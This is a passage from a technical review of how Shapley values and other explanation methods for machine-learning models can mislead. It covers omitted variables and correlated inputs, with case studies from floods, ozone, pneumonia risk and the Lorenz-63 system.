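$T$ is likely to be 1 when $A$ and $B$ match and 0 when they differ, so knowing only one of them helps little. $A$ alone raises the best attainable accuracy from 50% to 52.5%. $C$ has four values, each of which nearly determines the pair, and $C$ alone raises accuracy to 82%. $A$ and $B$ together raise it to 90%, and adding $C$ to them gives no further improvement. The Shapley value of $C$ is 0.220, more than the combined value of the two direct causes, $A$ and $B$ (0.090 each). But Ma and Tourani prove that in a simple chain, the variable nearer the outcome always scores higher. Without the graph, a reader can't tell from the ranking whether a feature is a direct cause, an indirect one or neither.

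The individual terms averaged in a Shapley value are more informative than the average. Under the same assumptions, a direct cause or direct effect improves the prediction whichever other features the model already has, so a single term of zero rules out a direct link. But this test fails when a variable is missing. In the snowmelt example, wind affects runoff only through evaporative demand, so it adds nothing to a model that already has demand and temperature. If temperature wasn't recorded, wind improves the prediction both alone and alongside demand, which makes it look like a direct cause or effect of runoff.

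### Tests against known effects

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. In 42% of the papers, the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, such as which smartphone features customers prefer, which customers are likely to leave or what satisfies hotel guests. Another 15% used ambiguous language.

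To test how often such conclusions would be right, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications. Approval depended on a linear formula with ten features, and a neural network predicted it correctly 86% of the time. They compared SHAP values for 100 applicants with the true effects. SHAP did no better than random numbers at identifying the direction of the effects or ranking their importance. In another 100 datasets with independent features and no noise, SHAP generally gave the right direction less than half the time when there were more than about 20 features.

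These results partly reflect how the researchers scored SHAP. A SHAP value measures a departure from the average, so a feature that helps applicants has a negative value for everyone below average on it. Even a perfect model would fail this test of direction about half the time. To correct for this, Ragodos and colleagues divide each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, which gives the feature's coefficient in a linear model. In the loan data, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from about zero to about 0.6.

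The correction does not solve the problem, because errors remained even with a network that separated approved from rejected applicants almost perfectly. For example, being married makes approval more likely in the simulation, partly because married applicants more often have a cosigner, but SHAP and LIME almost never gave marriage the right sign. When the researchers made marriage and having a cosigner independent, both methods got the sign right more often.

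de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, compared SHAP with methods that train more than one model. Their own method trains models on many random subsets of the features, keeps the most accurate quarter, and averages how much each feature adds to those models' accuracy. They tested five methods on six simulated datasets, and the table shows three of the results.

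| Dataset and measure | SHAP | LOCO | Shapley Marginal Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: share of credit given to variables in the outcome's equation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two strongly correlated features: angle between the scores and the true weights (0 is perfect) | 1.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Several strongly correlated features: same angle | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

SHAP had an average rank of 3.67 out of 5, and Shapley Marginal Surplus had an average rank of 1.17. But the tests measure how well methods find the variables in the outcome's equation. A real cause that acts only through a mediator isn't in that equation, so any importance a method assigns to it counts as an error. Effects of the outcome can also still score high when the model is refitted, as the LOCO scores for the downstream gauge show.

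### Causes of the prediction

The argument that a model's inputs cause its prediction gives marginal Shapley values a causal meaning. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make it precise by distinguishing a feature's true value from the number someone feeds into the model. Changing that number leaves the other inputs as they were. If we set the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$ and draw the rest from their usual distribution, the average output is

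$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

which is the marginal value function. The calculation needs no other causal knowledge.

That argument is sound, but it concerns a computer program's output. Janzing and colleagues state that they are "not talking about the causal relation between any features in the real world". Entering a downstream water level one unit higher raises the runoff forecast by 0.8 but doesn't change the runoff itself. A feature's effect on the forecast matches its effect on the outcome only if the fitted function also describes how the features produce the outcome. Omitting a confounder breaks that match, as does including an effect of the outcome as a feature.

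### Building in a causal graph

Other researchers use known causal relationships when computing the scores. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020), Frye, Rowat and Feige drop the symmetry axiom and average only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. Each cause then gets credit for everything it predicts through its effects, which get credit only for what they add to the prediction.

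The method does not require a full graph. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, and specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. This rule allows one in 495 possible orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income.

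Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function to $v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, this time with the intervention taking place in the world instead of at the model's inputs. In one of their examples, season $x_1$ affects temperature $x_2$, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, $f=\beta x_2$. Both features have mean 0, and the average temperature in season $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The calculation has four steps:

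1. With neither feature set, the average prediction is 0.
2. Setting the season to $x_1$ shifts the temperature, so the average prediction becomes $\alpha\beta x_1$.
3. Setting the temperature to $x_2$ makes the prediction $\beta x_2$, whatever the season.
4. Setting both also gives $\beta x_2$.

Season adds $\alpha\beta x_1$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its causal Shapley value is $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$. Temperature gets the remainder, $\beta x_2-\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$.

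Now suppose the arrow points from $x_2$ to $x_1$ instead, and the data look the same. Setting $x_1$ no longer changes $x_2$, so the average prediction in step 2 stays at 0 and $x_1$ gets no credit. The table shows how much of $\alpha\beta x_1$ each method gives to $x_1$.

| Method | $x_1$ affects $x_2$ | $x_2$ affects $x_1$ | A third variable affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | None | None |
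| Conditional | Half | Half | Half |
| Asymmetric | All | None | Half |
| Causal | Half | None | None |

Marginal and conditional Shapley values do not use the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values can represent only direct effects. For example, if it is 13 °C on an autumn day and on a winter day, the marginal explanation of the predicted bike rentals is the same for both days, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

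Another criticism of asymmetric Shapley values is that they can change when a causal arrow is added between features, even if the arrow represents no actual effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is "yes", and each feature is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Whenever the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. If an arrow is drawn from one feature to the other, the asymmetric values are 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even if the first has no influence on the second.

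A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper on causal Shapley values, asked why it makes sense to intervene on the known features when the aim is to see how the model behaves without the others (NeurIPS, 2020). The method also explains the model's output, not the outcome. In the breakfast example, Martin and Haufe found that it still gives carbohydrate a negative score of $-0.08\,(C-60)$ on the log-odds scale, half the marginal value. They also describe a variant called do-Shapley, which replaces the prediction with the outcome and correctly gives both carbohydrate and glucose a score of zero. But do-Shapley requires the real effect of each intervention on the outcome, which is what a scientist reading the scores hoped to learn.

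### When the graph lacks a variable

The last column of the table shows how a feature's score can change when the graph omits a common cause. In another example from Heskes and colleagues, obesity ($x_1$) and sleep apnoea ($x_2$) are related through a shared genetic predisposition, and the model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone. If the analyst knows that the two conditions have a common cause, obesity gets a causal Shapley value of zero, even though nobody has recorded the genes. If the analyst instead leaves out the common cause and draws an arrow from obesity to apnoea, the graph fits the data equally well, but obesity gets half of $\alpha\beta x_1$.

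When the missing variable also affects the outcome directly, a correct graph of the remaining features is not enough, because the fitted model is already biased. Without temperature, the snowmelt model with wind $w$ and demand $x$ is $1.13x-1.07w$. Suppose the analyst correctly draws an arrow from wind to demand and computes asymmetric Shapley values. Demand averages $0.5w$ when the wind is $w$, so wind, which comes first, gets

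$$1.13\times0.5w-1.07w=-0.5w.$$

This is wind's true total effect, since each unit of wind raises demand by 0.5 and each unit of demand lowers runoff by 1. Demand gets the remainder, $1.13\,(x-0.5w)$, although its true contribution is $-(x-0.5w)$. Using the graph therefore corrects wind's score but leaves demand's with the wrong sign. The correction for wind works only because wind is unrelated to temperature, which the analyst could not check without a temperature record.

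## What has been seen in hydrology, atmospheric science and medicine

In a simulation, the researcher knows what the model lacks. With patient records or field measurements, someone has to notice that a score or a simulated response conflicts with medical practice or physics, and then work out why. The cause may be a missing variable, but strongly correlated inputs can cause similar errors even when nothing important is missing.

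### A missing treatment: asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case predates SHAP. In the mid-1990s, an American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the episode.

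Doctors consider pneumonia more dangerous for people with asthma, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models that predicted risk of death had no data on how intensively the hospital had treated each patient, so the effect of the treatment appeared to be an effect of asthma.

Suppose 12% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Patients with asthma would have a 20% risk of death under the same care, but they receive intensive care, which cuts their risk to 8%. If one patient in ten has asthma, the average risk in the records is 11.6%. A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma then gives asthma a Shapley value of −3.6 percentage points for a patient who has it. A hospital that sent such patients home because of this score would raise their risk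 from 8% to 20%.

Asthma affects the treatment patients receive, which affects their survival, so the negative score correctly describes the total effect of asthma under the hospitals' existing practice. It is a bad guide to who can safely stay at home, because sending a patient home changes the treatment. Adding a column for intensive care would not have fixed this easily, because nobody knows a patient's treatment at admission, and if nearly all asthmatic patients receive intensive care, the records contain few cases that show what happens without it.

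The project's most accurate model, a neural network, ranked a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. The researchers still preferred logistic regression for use on real patients. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they feared that it had learned similar patterns that had not shown up in a readable rule.

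### Missing rainfall and groundwater: floods in the UK

Researchers noticed the asthma rule because it was readable and obviously wrong. A more systematic approach is to train the same type of model on a growing list of features and see what changes. In *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*, Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) did this for winter floods in 134 UK catchments, the areas of land that drain to a river gauge. They chose catchments with little human interference and defined a flood as a peak in the top 1% of a river's daily flows. They trained random forests on floods from 1969 to 2010 and used them to predict the size of floods from 2011 to 2021.

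The first model received only each catchment's latitude and longitude. Later models added, in order:

- the day's weather pattern, one of 30 standard types of pressure map
- the patterns of the three previous days
- properties of the catchment, such as its area and aridity
- rainfall, temperature and evaporative demand on the day of the flood
- rainfall over the three previous days

A seventh model dropped the coordinates, the weather patterns and any features that the others could largely predict.

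The first UK-wide model, which used only latitude and longitude, had an $R^2$ of 0.66. The sixth model reached 0.84 and the pruned one 0.83. In the first model, the efficiency axiom forces the two coordinates to share all the credit for every prediction, even though latitude does not cause floods. The coordinates are proxies for whatever differs between catchments, including rainfall, soil and slope.

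The coordinates lost credit once more informative features were added. In a preprint of *Can Weather Patterns Contribute to Predicting Winter Flood Magnitudes Using Machine Learning?* (Ford, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), the SHAP ranking for the sixth feature set put the aridity index (evaporative demand divided by rainfall) first and rainfall on the day second. The coordinates were not among the leading features. A referee called this "weird", given how well the coordinates had predicted floods on their own, but also offered a likely explanation, that a model uses latitude and longitude to identify each catchment. Ford and colleagues likewise suggest that aridity replaced the coordinates in representing a spatial pattern that they had captured in the simpler models.

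Checking the models' accuracy would not have revealed that the coordinates were only proxies. In the preprint, models that included catchment properties but not yet rainfall were generally no more accurate than models with coordinates alone. The results for north-west England and north Wales show this step by step.

| Features available to the model | $R^2$ on later floods |
|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.46 |
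| + weather patterns, same day and three previous days | 0.30 |
| + catchment properties | 0.37 |
| + rainfall, temperature and evaporative demand on the day | 0.69 |
| + rainfall on the previous days | 0.75 |

The weather patterns made predictions worse, although they are linked to floods. One stormy pattern occurred on 19% of flood days across the UK. Weather patterns affect floods through rainfall, so a pattern would score low in the full model, which includes rainfall, even if it mattered. But the patterns did not help before rainfall was added either. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of scale, because a pressure map of the whole region gives little information about how much rain falls on one small catchment.

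In the pruned UK model, aridity again ranked first, followed by rainfall on the day and the day before. The aridity index is a long-term average with a single value for each catchment, so it cannot explain why one storm produced a larger flood than another on the same river. It ranks first because floods differ so much between catchments. The accuracy figures for all floods together also reflect these differences. In south-west England and south Wales, the regional model had an $R^2$ above 0.8 for all floods together, but between −0.94 and 0.69 for individual catchments.

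The direction of aridity's effect also reversed between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, drier catchments had higher SHAP values, which contradicts the accepted view that floods are smaller in drier places. Ford and colleagues suggested that this might be due to interactions with other features, or to heavy rain running off very dry ground quickly. In the published paper, wetter catchments have higher values, as expected on physical grounds. The two versions used different rainfall data as well as different features, so it is unclear from them whether removing features corrected the sign.

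Much of central and eastern England lies on permeable chalk, where floods depend heavily on how much water the ground already holds, but none of the feature sets included groundwater levels, soil moisture or snowmelt. The regional model's $R^2$ was only 0.37 with all the features and 0.33 after pruning. Fixed properties such as the baseflow index (the share of a river's flow that comes from slow sources such as groundwater) ranked higher than elsewhere. The index was probably the nearest substitute for the groundwater level, but it can't show whether the chalk was full or empty on the day of a storm. A reader could suspect a problem from the low $R^2$ in this region, but not from the $R^2$ of 0.84 for the whole country.

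In the European Geosciences Union blog post *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, Ford writes that the "most important" features kept changing when she added predictors or changed the scale or method. She warns that a feature may be a proxy for something nobody measured, and she treats importance as evidence about a model under one particular setup.

### Missing emissions: ozone

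Ground-level ozone forms when sunlight acts on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, so emissions of these pollutants are a major driver. In *Deciphering the impacts of meteorology on surface ozone variability in eastern China*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five tree-based models to predict daily ozone in three regions from 2013 to 2023 without using emissions as an input. They used 14 weather variables, the day of the year and the number of days since 1 January 2013. They describe the day count as a proxy for slow changes in emissions and background ozone.

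In the North China Plain and the Yangtze River Delta, all five models attributed more than half of the rise in ozone between 2013 and 2019 to the proxy, a count of days. Ye and colleagues interpret this as the effect of changing emissions. Other research supports this interpretation, because China's early clean-air measures cut nitrogen oxides, and such cuts can increase ozone in cities where organic compounds limit its formation. But a count of days can stand for anything that changed gradually over the period. Its share also depended on the model. In the Pearl River Delta, three models attributed about 46% of the rise to it, and the other two only about 28%.

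A day count is also a poor substitute for emissions that vary with the weather. Ye and colleagues note that heat speeds up ozone formation and increases emissions from human sources and plants. If the model's inputs don't include emissions, temperature's score can combine both effects. That total is useful for predicting ozone in a hotter summer, but it is too large for a regulator who wants to separate the weather's contribution from that of emissions. If a burst of industrial pollution coincided with a heatwave, the weather's scores could include the effect of that pollution too.

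Ye and colleagues deliberately left out chemical measurements, saying that including other pollutants would probably have made the models more complex and harder to interpret.

Miyazaki, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying drivers of surface ozone bias in global chemical reanalysis*, used a random forest to predict the error in surface ozone in a reanalysis, a reconstruction of the past atmosphere that combines a chemical model with satellite observations. The 28 inputs came from the reanalysis and included emissions. Emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide were among the significant contributors, especially in East Asia. A high score here means that the error varies with a feature, not necessarily that ozone does.

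Some features in this study still seem to stand in for other variables. Formaldehyde was the leading contributor in North America from May to October, and Miyazaki and colleagues think this probably reflects emissions from vegetation. The emissions data are also coarse, with grid cells roughly 125 kilometres wide at the equator, and the reanalysis cannot resolve the local emissions and chemistry that affect ozone in cities. A model that includes emissions as a feature may therefore still lack the emissions that matter at a given station.

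Miyazaki and colleagues wanted to learn about physical processes, so they left out latitude and the day of the year, even though earlier studies had found them useful for prediction. This choice avoids the address problem of the flood models. They also say that the drivers they identified need rigorous checking against established science.

### Correlated inputs: rainfall and runoff

Hydrologists increasingly forecast river flow with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), neural networks that process a sequence of days and carry information from each day to the next. Kirchner (2026) writes in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* that their accuracy is impressive but how they achieve it remains unclear.

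Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, tested an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well. They traced how the simulated flow responded over time to an isolated pulse of rain, warmth or evaporative demand, rather than ranking the model's inputs. A hydrologist can compare such a response directly with physics.

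In more than 70% of the catchments where rain dominates, a brief rise in temperature increased the simulated flow even without rain. It also made the simulated catchment pass water on faster. With no snow to melt, warming should if anything reduce the flow by increasing evaporation. In snowy catchments, the network often treated evaporative demand as a driver of meltwater, although this demand removes water from a basin and does not melt snow.

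The second error resembles the one in the invented snowmelt example, where evaporative demand got a positive coefficient, although this network had a temperature record and that model did not. In spring, temperature and evaporative demand rise together while the snow melts, so a network can predict meltwater from either or both.

Bayati and colleagues list several possible origins for these errors:

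- Temperature and flow may follow the same seasonal cycle without one driving the other.
- Training on catchments with different regimes may mix up their responses. A network that has learned from snowy basins that warmth brings water could apply this where there is no snow.
- Networks tend to settle for simple shortcuts that predict well.
- The inputs may lack a driver, or the network may not represent a process.

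Only the last of these involves a missing variable, and the evidence does not favor it over the others. The study does show that a network can predict accurately and still respond to its inputs in physically impossible ways.

Such an error matters in a climate projection, because the projection changes one input without the changes that used to accompany it. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) tested this in 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes by comparing an LSTM with three conventional models built on physical processes. All four models received temperature, precipitation and evaporative demand. On historical data, the LSTM predicted river flow substantially better than the other three.

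Wi and Steinschneider then raised temperatures in the historical record by 4 °C, left precipitation unchanged and recalculated evaporative demand with two formulas. The Hamon formula estimates demand from temperature and is known to exaggerate how much demand grows in a warmer climate. The Priestley–Taylor formula is based on the energy available for evaporation and gives a smaller increase. A model that has learned that water loss depends on evaporative demand should therefore predict less water loss with the Priestley–Taylor formula.

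The conventional models behaved this way, with a median loss of flow of 17% to 25% using the Hamon formula and 6% to 9% using Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM lost 20% even with Priestley–Taylor. It had evidently learned to infer evaporation from temperature, which works on historical data because temperature, sunlight and evaporative demand rise and fall together through the year. The extra 4 °C came without extra sunlight, so that correlation no longer held.

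No variable was missing from this LSTM. A second network, trained on 531 watersheds across the United States without evaporative demand as an input, lost 25%. This is not a clean test of omission, because the second network could have estimated much of the demand from its radiation and vapour pressure inputs, and because it was trained on a different set of watersheds.

Comparing two modified networks helps to locate the fault. One could not release more water than had fallen as precipitation, but its water losses still depended little on which formula was used to calculate evaporative demand. The other had the same limit and a built-in link between evaporative demand and evaporation, and it responded to the two formulas much as the conventional models did.

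Future climate cannot be observed, so the benchmark here is a set of other models, supported by the physics of evaporation. The direction of the error, and even the sign of the predicted response, can depend on which rivers were in the training data. In an earlier study of 15 Californian watersheds, Wi and Steinschneider found that an LSTM often predicted that warming would increase annual runoff. The network trained on 531 watersheds made that mistake less often.

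### Correlated inputs: ozone and the weather

The Chinese ozone models lacked emissions and also had strongly correlated weather inputs. Ye and colleagues saw the effect of the correlation by comparing the five models. In the North China Plain, all five predicted ozone well, with $R^2$ between 0.80 and 0.88 on held-out days. Ye and colleagues used the SHAP values for temperature to estimate how much ozone rises for each degree of summer warming, which matters for climate policy. The estimates ranged from 1.74 to 2.70 parts per billion per degree, so the highest was 55% above the lowest. In the Pearl River Delta, they ranged from 0.80 to 1.43.

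Temperature is highly correlated with sunlight, evaporation, surface pressure and the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, and the models' importance scores for these features differed. In the North China Plain, CatBoost scored temperature higher than any other model did, and sunlight and pressure-level height lower. Ye and colleagues removed the four features that overlap with temperature and retrained the models, but the differences remained. They attributed this to the day of the year, which is also correlated with temperature. Removing the day of the year reduced the differences but made all five models less accurate.

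That experiment shows the risk of removing correlated features to make models agree. Without the day of the year, temperature can absorb, in all five models, any seasonal influence that the other inputs do not capture, so closer agreement need not mean greater accuracy. Ye and colleagues kept the correlated features to avoid losing information about real processes, and accepted the wider spread.

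Ye and colleagues also ranked the features of one model by SHAP, by permutation importance and by a score based on how much each feature improves the splits in the trees. The rankings were inconsistent. They concluded that such scores can reliably separate influential features from unimportant ones, but not much more. That conclusion is reasonable for features that overlap this much, provided that "influential" means influential in the model.

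### All inputs known: the Lorenz-63 system

In all these cases, researchers judge the scores against incomplete knowledge of the real system. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, removed that difficulty by using Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Three equations describe it completely:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10\,(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x\,(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

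The true sensitivities follow from the equations. In the second equation, for example, an extra unit of $x$ changes the growth rate of $y$ by $28-z$, so it raises that rate when $z$ is below 28 and lowers it when $z$ is above 28. Higgs and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current values of $x$, $y$ and $z$. No input was missing, and the network's $R^2$ on held-out data was 0.9999.

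The researchers compared seven explanation methods with reference scores calculated from the equations, without using the network. Because the methods measure different quantities, they built a separate reference for each of three groups: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients that compare the input with a chosen baseline. For six of the seven methods, the sizes of the scores correlated with those in their own group's reference at 0.86 to 0.99. Against a reference for another group, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. A nearly correct score can therefore look badly wrong to someone who mistakes it for a different kind of score.

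A trajectory of the Lorenz system circles one of two lobes, then crosses to the other. The remaining errors in the explanations were largest on the lobes, where a small change in the starting state makes little difference and the network's forecasts were most accurate. The explanations matched the physics best in the crossing region, where a tiny change can decide which lobe comes next and forecasting is hardest.

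Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how strongly errors grow. In the crossing region, a network with the wrong sensitivities would make large forecasting errors, so training forces it to learn the right ones. On the lobes, many wrong sensitivities predict almost as well as the right ones. The shape of the data may add to the problem. The system's states lie close to a thin, butterfly-shaped surface, so the training data contain little information about what would happen to a state just off it. Agreement is also easier in the crossing region because one direction of change outweighs the others, so an explanation mainly has to get that direction right.

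Comparisons for full-scale weather models have given mixed results. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of the storm Xynthia in which an AI model's gradients highlighted the same narrow band of moisture as a conventional model's sensitivities. In another study, the AI weather model GraphCast overestimated the sensitivity to moisture about tenfold. The conventional models in these studies are also approximations. Nobody has yet tested whether the explanations of operational AI models are also least physical where their forecasts are best.

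## Whether other interpretability methods do better

An interpretability method can mislead by misdescribing a model or by correctly describing a model that is wrong about the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes between judging an explanation against the process that generated the data and judging it against the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. The paper uses the second standard, testing methods on artificial data whose parts can be removed cleanly, such as the wings in a drawing of a bird. It defines a part's true importance as the change in the prediction when that part is removed. Even by this standard, the nine widely used methods it tested had significant limitations.

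The snowmelt model without air temperature gives evaporative demand a coefficient of +0.6, but the true effect of evaporative demand on runoff is −1. A method that described the model more faithfully would still report +0.6. To do better than Shapley values here, a method would have to indicate that the model's coefficient differs from the true effect.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

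Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at describing the model. Their main theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, meaning that its scores add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction over a chosen baseline. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

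The difficulty arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a runoff model uses only temperature, the baseline is an average day with temperature 0, and the day to be explained has temperature 1. In one model, the prediction equals the temperature. In another, it rises to 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5, then falls by 1 for each additional unit of temperature. Both models predict 0 at temperature 0 and 1 at temperature 1, so completeness requires a temperature score of +1 for both. But slightly warmer weather would raise the first model's prediction and lower the second's.

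Now suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the prediction rises or falls with a feature near $x$. Let the rule's specificity be the probability that it answers "rises" when that is correct, and its sensitivity the probability that it answers "falls" when that is correct, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

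A rule that ignores the model and answers "falls" with a fixed probability already achieves equality, which is what "no better than random guessing" means. Bilodeau and colleagues' proof extends the example to any two local behaviours by constructing two models with the same score, one with each behaviour near $x$. A rule that uses only the score must treat both models alike, so making it more accurate on one makes it less accurate on the other.

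The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of $x$, and the model class must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near $x$ with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP gets the direction wrong half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on ordinary models by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both at predicting which direction the model's prediction would move and at identifying the features it was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets,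 but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

Changing the input and rerunning the model many times is more reliable. For ten features and a model whose slope has a known limit, about 20,000 runs can show whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

But the snowmelt model is linear, so the theorem does not apply to it, and its marginal Shapley values already describe it exactly. Running it 20,000 times would still not show that temperature was missing.

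### Salient inputs and informative inputs

In a well-known 2019 case, an attribution map for a network that distinguished horses from cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, and researchers took the map as evidence that such methods can expose a network's reliance on a spurious clue. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the watermark would have stood out anyway.

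They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs in three settings:

- **Confounded:** a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- **Balanced:** it appeared on half of each.
- **No watermark:** it appeared on none of the training images.

The networks in the confounded setting did use the clue. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar images, but only 79% of the time on balanced ones.

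Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, hardly reflected this difference. In all three settings, the watermark's area received about twice the image's average importance if the test image had a watermark, and about the average if it did not. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the area's importance, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, produced similar maps.

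Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged. But for three of the five methods, including the version of SHAP, the watermark now generally lowered the area's importance instead of raising it.

A high score for an uninformative watermark can be faithful to the model. A network in the balanced setting may use the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the fur underneath. Networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when one appeared, so it did affect their output. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which discards the direction in which the watermark pushed the prediction. Still, finding a spurious clue requires telling the confounded network from the balanced one, and these maps barely differed between the two. The experiments used only photographs,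 so they do not show how strong the effect is in tables of measurements.

Attribution maps also vary between equally good networks. *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of 0.52 between maps from heart-recording classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Caraker and colleagues proved that some such disagreement is unavoidable when features are interchangeable.

### Irrelevant features with non-zero Shapley values

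In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to exact Shapley values, not just approximations. One of their examples works like an alarm with a switch $x_1$ and two sensors, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The alarm copies $x_2$ when the switch is on and $x_3$ when it is off. All eight combinations of inputs are equally likely.

Suppose the switch is on, the first sensor is off and the second is on. The alarm is silent, and the second sensor cannot change that. Yet its Shapley value is 1/8, because knowing only that the second sensor is on raises the chance of an alarm from 1/2 to 3/4.

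If all three inputs are on, the alarm sounds and the switch has a Shapley value of zero. Learning that the switch is on raises the chance of an alarm from 3/4 to 1 if we know only that the first sensor is on, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if we know only that the second is on. These contributions cancel. Huang and Marques-Silva still consider the switch relevant because "switch on, first sensor on" is enough to guarantee the alarm, and neither fact is enough alone.

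The criticism depends on their definition of relevance. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of input values that guarantees the output. A Shapley value instead averages what a feature adds across all states of partial knowledge, including those in which the switch's position is unknown. The two definitions measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not an error in either. The 1/8 also depends on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. If the switch were always on, the second sensor's value would be zero. The example does refute the common belief that a non-zero value means changing the feature would change this prediction.

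Huang and Marques-Silva propose ranking features by how often they appear in the minimal sufficient sets, with more weight for smaller sets. Irrelevant features would then always score zero, but listing all the sets can take exponential time. This ranking would not help with a missing variable either. In the snowmelt model, evaporative demand alone is sufficient for the prediction, though it is far from sufficient for the actual runoff.

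### Models that are readable by design

An analyst can avoid after-the-fact explanations by fitting a model that people can read directly, such as a short equation or a list of rules. Readers can then see the coefficient of +0.6, including its sign, which a SHAP bar chart would not show. A hydrologist will question that coefficient, as doctors questioned the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

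But the equation has the same bias as any other model fitted to the same inputs, and a reader notices the bias only if the result looks wrong. In the wage simulation, the inflated value of a college degree looks plausible, so readers would not notice it. Coefficients also give weight to suppressors. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the scores from several gradient-based methods reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear, so reading the weights directly has the same fault as those methods.

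Some hydrologists build networks with units that store water and a rule that water cannot appear or vanish. This design can expose some omitted variables. For example, if a river receives groundwater from a neighbouring basin, a network that can release only the rain and snow that fell on its own basin will predict too little flow. Omitting the temperature record would not break the rule, because temperature is not a quantity of water.

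The labels on the units can also mislead. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) examines networks with one unit intended for snow and another for soil moisture. Because training adjusts both units to match streamflow, they may not end up representing snow and soil water. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), a network trained only on streamflow from a snowy watershed had stores that tracked soil moisture better than snow. Its pathway for lost water followed daily precipitation and correlated weakly with estimates of evapotranspiration.

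### Reading a network's internal activity

Other methods examine the numbers a network computes between its inputs and its output. An LSTM carries a list of such numbers, its cell state, from one day to the next. In 2019, *NeuralHydrology* compared individual entries in this list with the snow and soil water in a conventional model. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, looked for the same kind of information across the whole list, using a technique called probing:

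1. They trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from precipitation, temperature, evaporative demand and fixed catchment properties. It never received snow or soil moisture data.
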